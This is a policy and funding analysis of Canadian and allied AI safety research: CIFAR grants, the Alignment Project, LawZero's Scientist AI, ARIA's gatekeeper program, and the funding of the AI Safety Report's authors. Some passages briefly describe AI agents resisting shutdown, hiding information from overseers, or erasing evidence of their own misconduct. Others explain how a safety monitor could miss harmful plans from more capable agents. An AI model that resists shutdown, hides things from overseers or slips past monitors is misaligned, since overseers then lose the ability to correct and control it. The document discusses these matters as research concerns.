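The program's clearest move towards long-term risk was to join the Alignment Project, a British fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. On 30 July 2025 the Canadian government announced that CIFAR would contribute C$1 million, about 3% of the project's C$29 million total. The other backers included Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund (Government of Canada, 2025). Canadian professors can therefore compete for grants funded by both governments and private backers.

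The project offers grants, computing power and introductions to private investors. BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* put the total grant money at C$1.8 million, but that is probably the limit for any one funded project, since it would be a very small part of the C$29 million. The computing power may be more useful to academics than the cash, because it allows experiments that a C$20,000 budget could not cover.

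Bengio sits on the project's expert advisory board with the computer scientists Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln. The government says the board guides the project, though its members may not choose individual grants. Bengio now advises on alignment research in both countries.

According to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026), CIFAR named four Canadian projects in February 2026, each with C$165,000 for one year and a possible second year. The first year costs C$660,000. The remaining C$340,000 of the C$1 million commitment would extend only two of the four at the same rate, so CIFAR will have to choose among them unless someone finds more money.

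Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, is studying failures so rare that ordinary tests miss them. A system that answers a billion questions a day and fails once in a million uses would fail about a thousand times a day. If a model passes n independent tests without failing, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses would therefore take about three million tests without a failure.

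Jiang plans to use standard statistical tools for rare events, which AI researchers have so far neglected. One is importance sampling, in which a tester picks more of the prompts likely to cause trouble, then gives each failure less weight to correct for the oversampling. This can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but only if the tester has some idea where the failures are. The estimate will not cover any kind of prompt that nobody thought to include.

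The other three projects are also theoretical. Linglong Kong, at the same university, is studying whether corrective training can reliably fix a model that has learned to deceive or to cheat on its goals, or whether developers need more fundamental safeguards. Jin is using game theory to look for provable limits on how groups of AI agents can misbehave. Yonatan Kahn, a University of Toronto professor, will train models on simulated particle physics data. Because he knows the rules that generated the data, he can check whether a model has discovered them or has found a shortcut that gives the right answers.

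CIFAR would have rejected these projects under the rules for its 2026 networks, which had to produce practical solutions. Joining the British fund allowed it to support basic research, which its own competitions were starting to exclude.

### How much of the C$27 million CIFAR has awarded

The table adds up the awards CIFAR has announced. For the second Catalyst round, the lower figure is the "over C$1 million" in the announcement, and the higher figure is the most that eight projects could receive under the call.

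| Round | Announced | Projects | Amount for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Catalyst Grants | June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 for one year | C$1 million |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 over two years | C$1.4 million |
| Alignment Project, first year | February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 | C$0.66 million |
| Second Catalyst round | March 2026 | 8 | Up to C$140,000 over two years | C$1 million to C$1.12 million |
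| All rounds | | 24 | | C$4.06 million to C$4.18 million |

The total is about 15% of C$27 million, or nearly 17% including the rest of the Alignment Project money. The program's own share is slightly lower if the Pidgin network figure includes the development centre's contribution. At an even pace, CIFAR would have committed about C$7.2 million by the end of March 2026, when the Canadian institute was 16 months old.

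It may well have done so, because the announced grants leave out the safety scientists at the three national institutes. Amii, for example, set up a five-person safety team in 2025 as a partner in the program (Amii, 2026). Administration, meetings and support for postdocs also cost money. Three new networks the same size as the first two would add C$2.1 million and bring the announced awards to about a quarter of the budget. CIFAR does not appear to have published how it will divide the rest between professors' projects and the institutes' own staff.

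## LawZero's move from private donors to government money

In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, a laboratory that exists to pursue Yoshua Bengio's ideas. By comparison, CIFAR's largest safety awards give C$700,000 to a team of up to six people. Bengio had settled LawZero's research direction before either government offered money, so the laboratory is the best available test of whether states will fund a senior academic's own safety agenda on a large scale.

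### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with about 15 researchers. It grew out of Mila, which remains its operating partner. Most leading AI companies are building agents, systems that pursue a goal by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. Bengio sees agents as the root of the danger because they have a reason to stop people from switching them off and to hide anything that might make people intervene. LawZero's alternative, Scientist AI, would only answer questions. At the launch, LawZero described such systems as learning mainly "to understand the world rather than act in it".

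Today's language models learn to predict what a person would write, whereas Scientist AI would try to explain why the person wrote it, a problem that Bengio's C$100,000 CIFAR grant also addresses. Scientist AI would first generate theories that could explain its data and give each one a probability. To answer a question, it would work out what each theory predicts and average the predictions, weighted by each theory's probability. It would then report the answer as a probability and write out its reasoning for people to check.

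The same procedure could make it a check on AI agents. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action causes harm:

p(harm | a, D) = Σ p(T | D) · p(harm | a, T),

where a is the proposed action, D is the data, and the sum runs over every theory T. If the result exceeded a limit chosen by people, ordinary software would block the action.

Suppose a coding agent asks to delete a folder of old log files. Scientist AI might assign a 90% probability to this being routine tidying, with a 0.1% chance of harm. It might assign 8% to a customer still needing the files, with a 30% chance of harm, and 2% to the agent erasing evidence of its own misconduct, with a 90% chance of harm. The weighted sum is 0.09% + 2.4% + 1.8%, or about 4.3%. With a limit of 1%, the software would block the deletion even though the most likely explanation is innocent.

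Choosing the limit is harder than the example suggests, because an agent may take thousands of actions. If 1,000 actions each carried an independent 0.1% risk of harm, the chance of at least one harmful result would be about 63%. A much lower limit would reduce that risk, but the monitor might then stop the agent so often that the owner would turn the monitor off.

LawZero also wants to use Scientist AI for research, including drug discovery. A system that explains data well would be valuable even to people with no interest in AI safety, which helps explain why LawZero has attracted such different funders.

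### Would it stay without goals?

The main technical doubt is whether a system that understands the world this well would remain only a predictor. Someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which step is most likely to achieve a goal and having a short program carry out each answer. Goals might also arise during training without anyone intending them. Training rewards accurate predictions, and a system whose answers influence events could learn to make its predictions come true.

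Bengio wants to prevent unintended goals by removing what he thinks gives them to today's models. Those models imitate people, who have goals, and companies then reward the models for completing tasks. Scientist AI would explain human writing instead of imitating it, and nobody would reward it for changing anything in the world. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that Scientist AI would also have no memory, which should make it harder for it to pursue a plan from one question to the next.

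These sensible precautions make accidental goals less likely, but they don't prove that there are none. They also do little to stop someone from deliberately building an agent on top of the system. If Scientist AI becomes very capable, its safety will depend partly on who can use it and for what.

A monitor must also understand the agent it is checking. If the companies' agents are much more capable, Scientist AI might approve a harmful plan because it cannot understand the plan. The averaging does not help, since it leaves out any theory the system never generated.

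In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism about solving these problems had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because of his latest research. LawZero goes further on its homepage and says that Scientist AI offers "strong safety guarantees" and eliminates the risks caused by misalignment. That claim is too strong for a system LawZero was still developing in September 2026.

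### From the first donors to the two governments

LawZero named five donors at its launch: the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Gifts from these and any other donors totalled nearly US$30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). LawZero does not appear to have published how much each donor gave.

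The Decoder described many of these donors as part of the effective altruism movement. The description fits Open Philanthropy best. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has long funded research on threats to human survival and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Tallinn and the institute both have connections to the movement, though neither is simply part of it. Schmidt Sciences, part of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, also funds many other kinds of science. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation mostly distributes other people's money, so it is hard to tell from its name who originally gave a donation.

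In August 2025 the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero (2025) announced that the grant brought its total funding to more than US$35 million. It did not disclose the grant's size, but the increase suggests roughly US$5 million if no other large gift arrived that summer. The Gates Foundation is best known for global health, so LawZero had already begun to raise money beyond donors who worry mainly about existential risk.

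The Canadian and German governments became involved with LawZero through an agreement about industry. In December 2025 their digital ministers, Evan Solomon of Canada and Karsten Wildberger of Germany, launched an alliance on AI and other technologies. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025), the ministers stressed the need for "commercial champions capable of competing globally" and planned a joint declaration to encourage companies to sell and adopt AI.

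Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration on AI in Munich on 14 February 2026. Most of it concerned computing power, research, commercialisation and training, but it also listed LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). It was a declaration of intent and promised LawZero no money.

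Canada went further five days later, when Solomon said at an event in New Delhi that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. LawZero was starting a campaign to raise money and grow to more than 200 staff, but could not yet tell The Logic how much it wanted to raise from the government or in total.

The commitment followed on 16 September at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montréal where Germany was the guest of honour. LawZero (2026) announced joint funding of "up to CAD $300 million", so the governments could pay less and still keep their promise. Some reporters left out "up to", including Alex Riehl, who wrote in BetaKit that LawZero had "secured" C$300 million.

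Private donors therefore took the early risk. They funded LawZero when it was a small team with a research proposal, and the governments promised much larger sums fifteen months later. A professor with the same idea but no rich supporters might never have got far enough to interest ministers.

### The unpublished terms

Neither government appears to have published how much of the C$300 million it is contributing, over what period, or on what conditions.

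The legal form of the funding is also unclear. In November 2026 the two ministers discussed their countries' recent announcements "to invest in LawZero", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026). The countries are unlikely to have bought a stake, because LawZero is a non-profit corporation without shareholders. Canada may use a contribution agreement, as it does with CIFAR. Under such agreements the government usually pays approved costs up to a ceiling, which would explain the words "up to". Germany may use a different arrangement. Neither country had announced a payment by early December 2026, though LawZero could have received one without an announcement.

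Two of the planned uses for the money are public: LawZero will open an office in Berlin and expand its work in Europe from there. The office may make it easier for Germany to contribute, since German research grants often require the recipient to have an establishment in the country.

Germany is building its own safety institute at the same time. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country formally decided to do so on 8 June 2026. It describes the institute's scope as unsettled and argues for a legal form that would allow more flexibility, including on pay. LawZero's researchers in Berlin could help the institute. LawZero could also make it harder for the institute to recruit, because few people have the necessary skills and LawZero may be able to pay them more than a German ministry can.

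The other planned use is computing power, including the infrastructure planned with Hypertec and 5C. *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) reports that only part of LawZero's computing will be in Canada, and LawZero does not appear to have announced where the rest will be. With its own machines, LawZero would not have to wait for time on a shared public supercomputer or rent everything from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which sell or develop the kind of AI that Bengio criticises.

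The governments call such infrastructure "sovereign", meaning a country can use it without depending on a foreign company or government. Here that independence would be incomplete, because LawZero acknowledges support from NVIDIA, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI, and Canada has no comparable supplier.

By a rough calculation, the full sum could cover 200 employees and about 570 high-end chips running continuously for five years. This assumes that employees cost an average of C$200,000 each a year, or C$200 million in total over five years, and that the remaining C$100 million buys 25 million chip-hours at C$4 each. LawZero could do serious experiments with that much computing and adapt existing models, but it could not keep up with companies that train on many thousands of chips at once. It would have more to spend on computing if it hired gradually,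 and less if the governments paid only part of the maximum.

### How much of the money is public

LawZero reports its donations in American dollars and the governments' commitment in Canadian dollars. Bloomberg Government's *Canada Funds Quantum Firms to Keep Them From Flocking to US* (December 2025) converted C$92 million to US$66.8 million, a rate of about C$1.38 to the American dollar. At that rate, the US$35 million LawZero had raised by August 2025 is worth about C$48 million.

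The table gives the public share of LawZero's known funding if the governments pay the whole C$300 million and if they pay half.

| | Governments pay the maximum | Governments pay half |
|---|---|---|
| Canada and Germany | C$300 million | C$150 million |
| Private donors, to August 2025 | C$48 million | C$48 million |
| Total | C$348 million | C$198 million |
| Public share | 86% | 76% |

Governments would be LawZero's main funders in both cases. Public money would exceed private donations once governments had paid more than C$48 million, about 16% of the maximum. The private total is more than a year old, and LawZero has been raising money since, so the true public share may be lower. But even if donors had doubled their contributions to C$96 million, the public share would still be 76% if governments paid the maximum. Until governments begin to pay, however, nearly all the money LawZero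 has received may be private.

The maximum of C$300 million is about eleven times the C$27 million that Ottawa gave Régis and Papernot's CIFAR program for all its professors and the safety scientists at three institutes. It is also three times the two federal commitments to the whole Canadian institute. Some of the money is German, so comparing Canada's share alone would be fairer. A 9% share would match the CIFAR program's budget. If Canada pays half, its C$150 million is still between five and six times that budget.

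CIFAR pays for part of a professor's work, while the university provides the salary and the building. LawZero has to employ its own staff and acquire computing power, which accounts for some of the gap. Even so, the commitment would change who directs publicly funded safety research in Canada. A council chooses the CIFAR projects from competing proposals, whereas Bengio, as LawZero's scientific director, sets the agenda for its staff.

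### Insulation from governments that pay

When LawZero began, it said that its non-profit structure would insulate it from market and government pressures. Its homepage now thanks "government partners" and describes LawZero as insulated from market pressures, without mentioning governments. LawZero may only have shortened the text, and Riehl repeated the older claim in September. But the newer wording is more accurate, because a non-profit has no shareholders who want a return, but its funders can still stop paying.

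Canada and Germany want more from LawZero than safety. Solomon said investing in it would strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity" and help ensure that the next generation of AI was built "on Canadian terms". Wildberger said in November the two countries wanted to develop trustworthy AI and harness its economic potential. LawZero, by contrast, has said AI should be developed as a global public good.

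These aims can coexist for a long time, because a laboratory in Montréal with an office in Berlin trains local researchers and uses local data centres no matter what it discovers. They would conflict if Scientist AI worked well as a research tool. LawZero might want to share it widely, or restrict it because others could turn it into an agent. Ministers who had paid for most of it might prefer to give their own companies early access. Bengio would then have to choose between his funders' wishes and the caution that LawZero's reputation depends on.

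A second conflict could arise over Cohere. The company agreed to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha in the week of the LawZero announcement, and the ministers have promised to support its growth. If LawZero tested one of Cohere's agents and found it dangerous, the finding would embarrass a company that both of LawZero's main funders want to succeed. The Canadian institute faces the same problem, but its staff work inside a government department, whereas LawZero can publish without asking a minister unless its funding agreements prevent it.

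Having two government funders gives LawZero some protection, because a minister who wanted to punish it could not stop the other country's payments. That protection is limited when both governments want the same thing, as they do with Cohere. LawZero appointed a board and an advisory council in January 2026. The board could refuse a condition that threatened the research, but refusing will be harder once LawZero has 200 salaries to pay.

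Private funding could also put pressure on LawZero. Its early donors chose it largely because they shared Bengio's fears, and they might have lost interest if his research had made him less worried. NVIDIA earns more when companies train larger models, so its support is another reason to be careful about calling LawZero "insulated". Public funders at least have to answer to parliaments, which could ask to see the agreements.

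### The arguments over the award

Solomon argued for public support in February, saying that safety research "cannot be an afterthought" and that Canada needed its own infrastructure for it. A company that sells AI agents has little reason to spend heavily on a system that would block some of the agents' actions, and even less reason to let an outsider run it. Universities are independent but lack the computing power, and the grants available to them are too small to buy it. The C$300 million award is modest by industry standards, since Amazon would spend that much in about 19 hours at the rate it expected to invest in 2025.

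News coverage was mostly favourable. *Canada is leading by example in AI* (McLauchlan, 2026) called safe-by-design AI something the industry "has shown it sorely needs". Few people seem to have criticised the award itself in public. Protesters gathered outside ALL IN, one of them interrupted Solomon on stage, and police found broken windows and graffiti against data centres at Mila that week. The protests were about AI and its infrastructure in general, but LawZero will spend part of its money on data-centre capacity, and people who oppose data centres may object to that even though it is for safety research.

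Stronger objections than the protesters' are that neither government appears to have held an open competition, and that they had named LawZero as a possible partner seven months before the announcement. Applicants for C$100,000 from CIFAR have to submit a proposal, which experts compare with others. The promise to LawZero is up to 3,000 times as large, so it is odd that there is less public evidence of scientific review. The governments may have commissioned a private assessment, but researchers with rival ideas cannot tell why theirs were not chosen, or whether anyone considered them.

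The size of the award also makes it a bet on a single approach. Scientist AI could fail if it develops goals, if it is too weak to judge advanced agents, or if companies decline to use it. Ministers could have lowered the risk of total failure by offering C$30 million each to ten laboratories with different ideas. But none of them could have afforded as much computing power as LawZero, and Canada may not have ten research groups ready to spend that much well.

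Government funding is also a weaker answer to critics of effective altruism than it first appears. Donors with ties to the movement helped start LawZero, and two governments then promised to expand the same agenda. Critics who think those donors exaggerate distant risks can reasonably object that taxpayers are now paying for the donors' priorities. But Bengio designed the research himself and the Gates Foundation also supported it, so the early donors' involvement is a poor reason to reject it. The incidents in which agents broke into other companies' systems have also made loss of control a less distant concern since those donors first gave.

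Concentrating so much money on Bengio is defensible if the governments release it in stages. They could pay first for a working monitor and ask independent researchers to test it on agents trained to hide harmful plans. If the monitor caught plans that simpler ones missed, without blocking too much ordinary work, the governments would have a good case for paying the rest. The unpublished terms may already include such a test.

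## Who pays the people who hold these roles

Bengio, Régis and Papernot presumably draw their basic salaries from the public universities that employ them, and their AI safety roles add little to that. CIFAR pays members of its research council a small honorarium. Britain has not said what, if anything, it paid Bengio for chairing the Report. Little, if any, of the C$300 million that Canada and Germany promised to LawZero will be Bengio's own income, and the same is true of most large sums that appear beside a professor's name.

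The table separates personal pay, research money and institutional money. Research money covers students, staff and computing. Institutional money goes to an organisation where the professor is one of many people. "Paid" covers posts the person holds, prizes, and money a recipient has acknowledged. "Promised" means the public record contains only an award or agreement, even if its term has ended. NSERC is Canada's federal research council for science and engineering, and IVADO is a Montréal consortium of universities that work on AI.

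| Person | Kind of support | Source | Money for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | University post | Université de Montréal | Personal pay | Paid |
| Bengio | Public chair | Canada CIFAR AI Chair | Research | Paid |
| Bengio | Public grant | NSERC Discovery Horizons, C$499,400, 2022–27 | Research | Promised |
| Bengio | Public grant | NSERC Herzberg Gold Medal, C$555,000, 2023–28 | Research | Promised |
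| Bengio | Public grant | CIFAR Catalyst Grant, C$100,000, 2025 | Research | Promised |
| Bengio | Public grants | IVADO, C$93.6 million (2016–23) and C$124.5 million (from 2023) | Institution | Promised |
| Bengio | Public grant | Canada and Germany, for LawZero | Institution | Promised |
| Bengio | Industry money | Share of the US$1 million Turing Award, which Google finances | Personal pay | Paid |
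| Bengio | Private donation | Killam Prize, C$100,000, 2019, from a family bequest | Personal pay | Paid |
| Bengio | Private donation | Open Philanthropy, US$1.6 million over four years from 2017 | Research | Promised |
| Bengio | Private donations | LawZero's donors | Institution | Paid |
| Régis | University post | Université de Montréal | Personal pay | Paid |
| Régis | Public chairs | Canada CIFAR AI Chair, Canada Research Chair | Research | Paid |
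| Régis | Public grant | IVADO, C$124.5 million (from 2023) | Institution | Promised |
| Régis | Industry money and private donations | None found | | |
| Papernot | University post | University of Toronto | Personal pay | Paid |
| Papernot | Public chairs | Canada CIFAR AI Chair, Inria International Chair | Research | Paid |
| Papernot | Public grants | Two NSERC grants, Ontario Early Researcher Award | Research | Paid |
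| Papernot | Public grant | NSERC and the Communications Security Establishment, C$5.6 million over four years, shared | Research | Promised |
| Papernot | Industry money | Part-time work at Google DeepMind | Personal pay | Presumably paid |
| Papernot | Industry money | Apple and Meta | Research | Paid |
| Papernot | Industry money | Companies that sponsor the Vector Institute | Institution | Paid |
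| Papernot | Private donation | Schmidt Sciences fellowship | Research | Paid |
| Papernot | Private donation | Sloan fellowship | Research | Promised |

### Bengio and Régis

Two federal grants name Bengio personally. NSERC's records of them, *Discovery Horizons* and *Gerhard Herzberg Canada Gold Medal for Science and Engineering*, give a combined value of about C$211,000 a year. The Discovery Horizons program supports interdisciplinary projects that researchers propose themselves, and the medal recognises outstanding scientists and engineers, so neither is reserved for AI safety. NSERC changed the value of the Discovery Horizons grant in July 2025, more than three years after it began, so a signed agreement does not reliably show how much a professor receives.

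The IVADO grant is far larger but funds a whole consortium. IVADO (2023) planned to use the C$124.5 million in federal money to generate a total of C$500 million over seven years, with Bengio leading several hundred researchers. The federal grant averages about C$17.8 million a year, more than three times the CIFAR program's average, but split evenly among 300 researchers it would come to about C$59,000 each a year. Counting the whole sum as support for safety would be misleading, because the Government of Canada (2023) presented the project as research on responsible AI and IVADO also wanted to increase AI adoption in every sector.

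Régis is the same consortium's director of social innovation and international policy, according to Brooks. Both of her chairs are federal, and there is no sign that a company or private donor funds her research. That is only weak evidence that none does, because legal scholars list their sponsors less consistently than computer scientists, who usually name them at the end of each paper.

### Papernot

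Papernot has the most varied support of the three. One of his NSERC grants involves the software company ServiceNow and Canada's defence research agency. *Confidential Guardian* (2025), which he co-wrote, acknowledges money or in-kind help from Apple, Meta, Schmidt Sciences and public funders. The paper is about using cryptography to stop people from abusing a model's ability to decline to answer. Large technology companies might one day have to submit to such checks, so their sponsorship did not keep him from working on a subject that could inconvenience them.

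A later paper Papernot worked on, *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026), acknowledges his Canadian and French chairs and the companies that sponsor the Vector Institute, but not Apple or Meta. The project also had a French government grant and time on a French public supercomputer. Authors usually thank only the funders of the specific project, so the omission doesn't show that Apple and Meta have stopped paying. His French chair runs from 2025 to 2027, according to the website of his research group, CleverHans.

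His connection with Google deserves more attention than any of these grants. The University of Toronto's research directory lists him as a research scientist at Google Brain, now part of Google DeepMind, from August 2018 to the present. Parts of that entry are out of date, but the university's law faculty says he still spends some of his time at Google. He therefore seems to work for a leading AI developer while helping to decide which Canadian studies of AI's dangers receive public money. Nothing suggests that this has affected a grant, but CIFAR does not appear to have said how much he works for Google, what Google pays him, or whether he steps aside from proposals that concern its products.

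Public funders also have interests. Papernot belongs to a team that won C$5.6 million from NSERC and the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. David Lie and 18 collaborators at four universities will share the money, according to the University of Toronto's *SRI Director David Lie and CS collaborators awarded $5.6 million*. An even split would give each about C$74,000 a year, enough to pay roughly one postdoctoral researcher.

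The two agencies had agreed to support research on four topics of strategic importance to the government, and Lie's project was the first. It covers every stage of building an AI system, from checking that nobody has tampered with the data to protecting privacy during training. Lie said the intelligence agency did not traditionally fund much academic research. Its involvement funds work that many of the professors would want to do anyway, but it also gives an agency that does secret work a say in the subject. Sheila McIlraith, who sits on the CIFAR program's council, is on the same team, so two of the people who allocate Canadian safety grants also share a grant themselves.

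Papernot has a fellowship from Schmidt Sciences to develop a technical framework for future AI regulation with a law professor and a computer scientist (the University of Toronto's *Nicolas Papernot receives AI2050 Early Career Fellowship from Schmidt Sciences*). Schmidt Sciences was also one of LawZero's first donors, so the same private funder has supported both the chair of the Report and a co-director of the CIFAR program.

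### Bengio's post at ARIA

Bengio took a second British role in August 2024, when the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, made him scientific director of its Safeguarded AI program. The program centered on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) describes the job as giving scientific and strategic advice across the program. It doesn't mention a salary or any control over the program's budget, which is now £59 million.

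He was to concentrate on two parts of the program, specialised AI systems and trials of a gatekeeper where failures are dangerous. In late 2025 ARIA gave up its original plan for the specialised systems, and it later cancelled a second round of trials in physical industries to concentrate on cybersecurity. Existing projects were to continue, including one on making pharmaceutical supply chains more resilient.

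ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that general-purpose models improved faster than the agency expected. ARIA now wants to build open-source tools that let any capable model write software along with a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. It is spending £22 million, about 37% of the program's budget, on eight projects to test whether this works for software and hardware in real use.

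David Dalrymple, who started the program, became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. ARIA's current list of five team members does not include Yoshua Bengio. There seems to be no announcement that he left, so he may have left quietly or may still be advising from outside. The biography on his website does not list ARIA among his main posts, although in autumn 2026 it still described him as chair of the Report, months after his published term was due to end.

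ARIA's change of course is relevant to the case for LawZero because Bengio's Scientist AI is also meant to check the actions of other agents, and ARIA said in 2024 that his research aligned closely with its gatekeeper. ARIA, a public agency, has moved away from building specialised systems of this kind, while two governments have promised a great deal of money to LawZero, which is building one. ARIA changed course because it judged that general models were advancing so quickly that its money would do more good elsewhere, not because it found that gatekeepers fail. LawZero will have to show why ARIA's reasoning does not apply to its own work. The episode also suggests that a famous scientist's influence is limited, since having Bengio as scientific director did not commit ARIA to the parts of the program closest to his research.

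### The people who write the Report

Seven people besides Bengio had leading roles in planning or writing the 2026 edition. Of the two lead writers, Carina Prunkl works for Inria and Stephen Clare lists no employer. The three chapter leads were Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford, Maksym Andriushchenko of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risk. The Hector Foundation, created by a co-founder of the software company SAP, funds much of the ELLIS Institute's work alongside the state of Baden-Württemberg, so not all donor money in AI research comes from effective altruism.

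The chair, Bengio, had two advisers, Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera. Mindermann works at Mila under Bengio's supervision, according to SCAI's *Sören Mindermann* (2025), a biography from a Singapore conference on AI, so he advised his own supervisor. Privitera founded and runs the KIRA Center. He was also a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to AIDAQ's *Daniel Privitera*. His colleague Philip Fox was one of the Report's four core writers. Tech Policy Press' *Philip Fox* calls KIRA an independent think tank in Berlin. It is unclear who funds KIRA, where Privitera worked while helping to produce two publicly commissioned documents.

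The count below covers these seven people, the other 28 writers and the 14 members of the secretariat. It leaves out the senior advisers, the Expert Advisory Panel and outside reviewers. Each person counts once, under the employer that Bengio and colleagues list. Bodies that belong to a government, such as Inria, ARIA and the UK AI Security Institute, count as government. Mila, the ELLIS Institute and the Alan Turing Institute have their own row because they combine public money with other sources. Think tanks and independent research groups count as non-profits, although a few, such as Apollo Research, Concordia AI and Telic Research, may have a different legal form.

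| Employer | Seven leading roles | Other writers | Secretariat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 1 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| Government bodies | 1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Institutes with mixed funding | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Non-profits and think tanks | 2 | 11 | 0 | 13 |
| Ordinary companies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No employer listed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 28 | 14 | 49 |

Thirteen of the 35 writers and advisers came from non-profits, almost as many as came from universities. Apart from the secretariat, only two people worked for government bodies. Britain therefore depends heavily on organisations outside government for people who can write about AI safety.

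It is harder to establish how many of those organisations depend on donations from effective altruists. Open Philanthropy recommended grants of US$600,000 over three years to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which employs one of the writers, and US$2 million over two years for safety research at Mila. At least eight of the 49 people therefore worked for an employer that Open Philanthropy has supported, seven of them at Mila. The number is probably much higher, since many of the remaining non-profits work on the risks Open Philanthropy cares about.

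But counting by employer can give absurd results. The seven people at Mila include Jonathan Barry, a member of the secretariat who once advised two Canadian prime ministers. Mila's *Jonathan Barry* lists him as director of policy in Bengio's office. A grant to Mila's researchers is no reason to think that Open Philanthropy pays him. If every past grant to an employer counted, many large universities would qualify too.

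Britain gave Mila money to pay the Report's writers, so a writer's employer may not be paying for any of that work. A writer from a donor-funded think tank might have taken a fee from Mila, worked on the Report during hours that the think tank was paying for, or both. Nobody has published the individual fees, so the share of the writing that donors subsidised is unknown.

### What a public commission proves

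Governments do not always pay to train the experts they commission, but it is mostly true that Canada paid to develop Bengio's expertise in deep learning. When he won the Herzberg medal, he thanked the Canadian government and said that without its support the country's AI ecosystem "would not have become what it is today", according to NSERC. Prizewinners tend to speak generously of the body giving them the prize, but his long record of federal grants and chairs supports his statement.

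The earliest grant in the table for his work on safety came from Open Philanthropy in 2017, while most of his public money was for AI research in general. Britain therefore appointed a scientist whose technical reputation rested largely on publicly funded work, but whose group did some of its first work on safety with a private donor's money.

The assumption fits Papernot less well. A Google fellowship supported his doctorate at Pennsylvania State University, and he then spent a year at Google before moving to Toronto in 2019 and taking up his federally funded chair. Canada recruited someone whom an American university and an American company had already helped to train. That may have been a bargain, but the CIFAR program's public budget does not show where its leaders trained.

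### What an old grant proves

Bengio's 2017 grant is a good test of the opposite claim, that a donor who once paid a professor still influences what he does. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) reports that Bengio said he could make good use of US$400,000 a year for safety research, and that Open Philanthropy gave him the full amount for four years. Another US$800,000 went to two McGill professors, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup.

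The donor let the professor choose his safety projects and funded him despite its advisers' doubts about parts of his plan. But it intended to discuss his results with him after six months and then every year, and it would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on directions it did not find promising. He therefore had a reason to keep the donor's opinions in mind if he wanted more money.

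Bengio's later behaviour suggests that the Open Philanthropy grant had little influence on his views. He was about two years into it when he read Stuart Russell's warning, and he carried on as before. The grant's original four-year term had ended by the time ChatGPT changed his mind.

It is more plausible that donors may have affected which young researchers learned about AI safety, and so whom Bengio could hire for the Report or LawZero, without changing his own opinions. Open Philanthropy wanted to bring talented students into safety research, and chose Bengio partly because so many of them passed through his laboratory. It says a later grant to Mila, for a project with the Université de Montréal and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also paid for students and postdoctoral researchers. Testing whether the grants had this effect would require following the careers of the students they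 supported, and there seems to be no public list of them.

A clause that let a donor veto publications, or a project that changed after a donor complained, would be better evidence of direct control. Current ties also matter more than past ones because the recipient still has something to lose, so Papernot's work for Google and LawZero's dependence on its funders deserve closer scrutiny than a grant from 2017.

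### Independence from effective altruism

Supporters of AI safety who cite these professors as proof that the field no longer depends on effective altruism have their best example in Régis, since every funder listed for her in the table is public. Papernot is nearly as good an example. He does receive private money, but it comes from technology companies, the Sloan Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, none of which exists to serve the effective altruism movement.

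Open Philanthropy's US$400,000 a year equaled about 4% of the yearly value of the large IVADO grant that Bengio led at the time, but it may have been most or all of the money set aside specifically for his safety research. Critics and defenders of the movement can therefore each cite a figure that supports their view. Bengio's connection to the movement later became closer when donors with ties to it helped pay for the launch of LawZero.

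Funding records also don't show what people believe. An academic on a federal salary may agree with effective altruists about everything, and one with an Open Philanthropy grant may think effective altruists' forecasts are wrong. Princeton's accounts, for example, would not have revealed Arvind Narayanan's scepticism about AI forecasts.

There is too little evidence to settle this question for the Report's staff. The UK government's 2024 rules call for transparency about contributors' interests, but the 2026 edition's front matter gives little beyond employers' names. The government could easily fix this by asking each writer to list their main sources of income and research funding over the previous three years.
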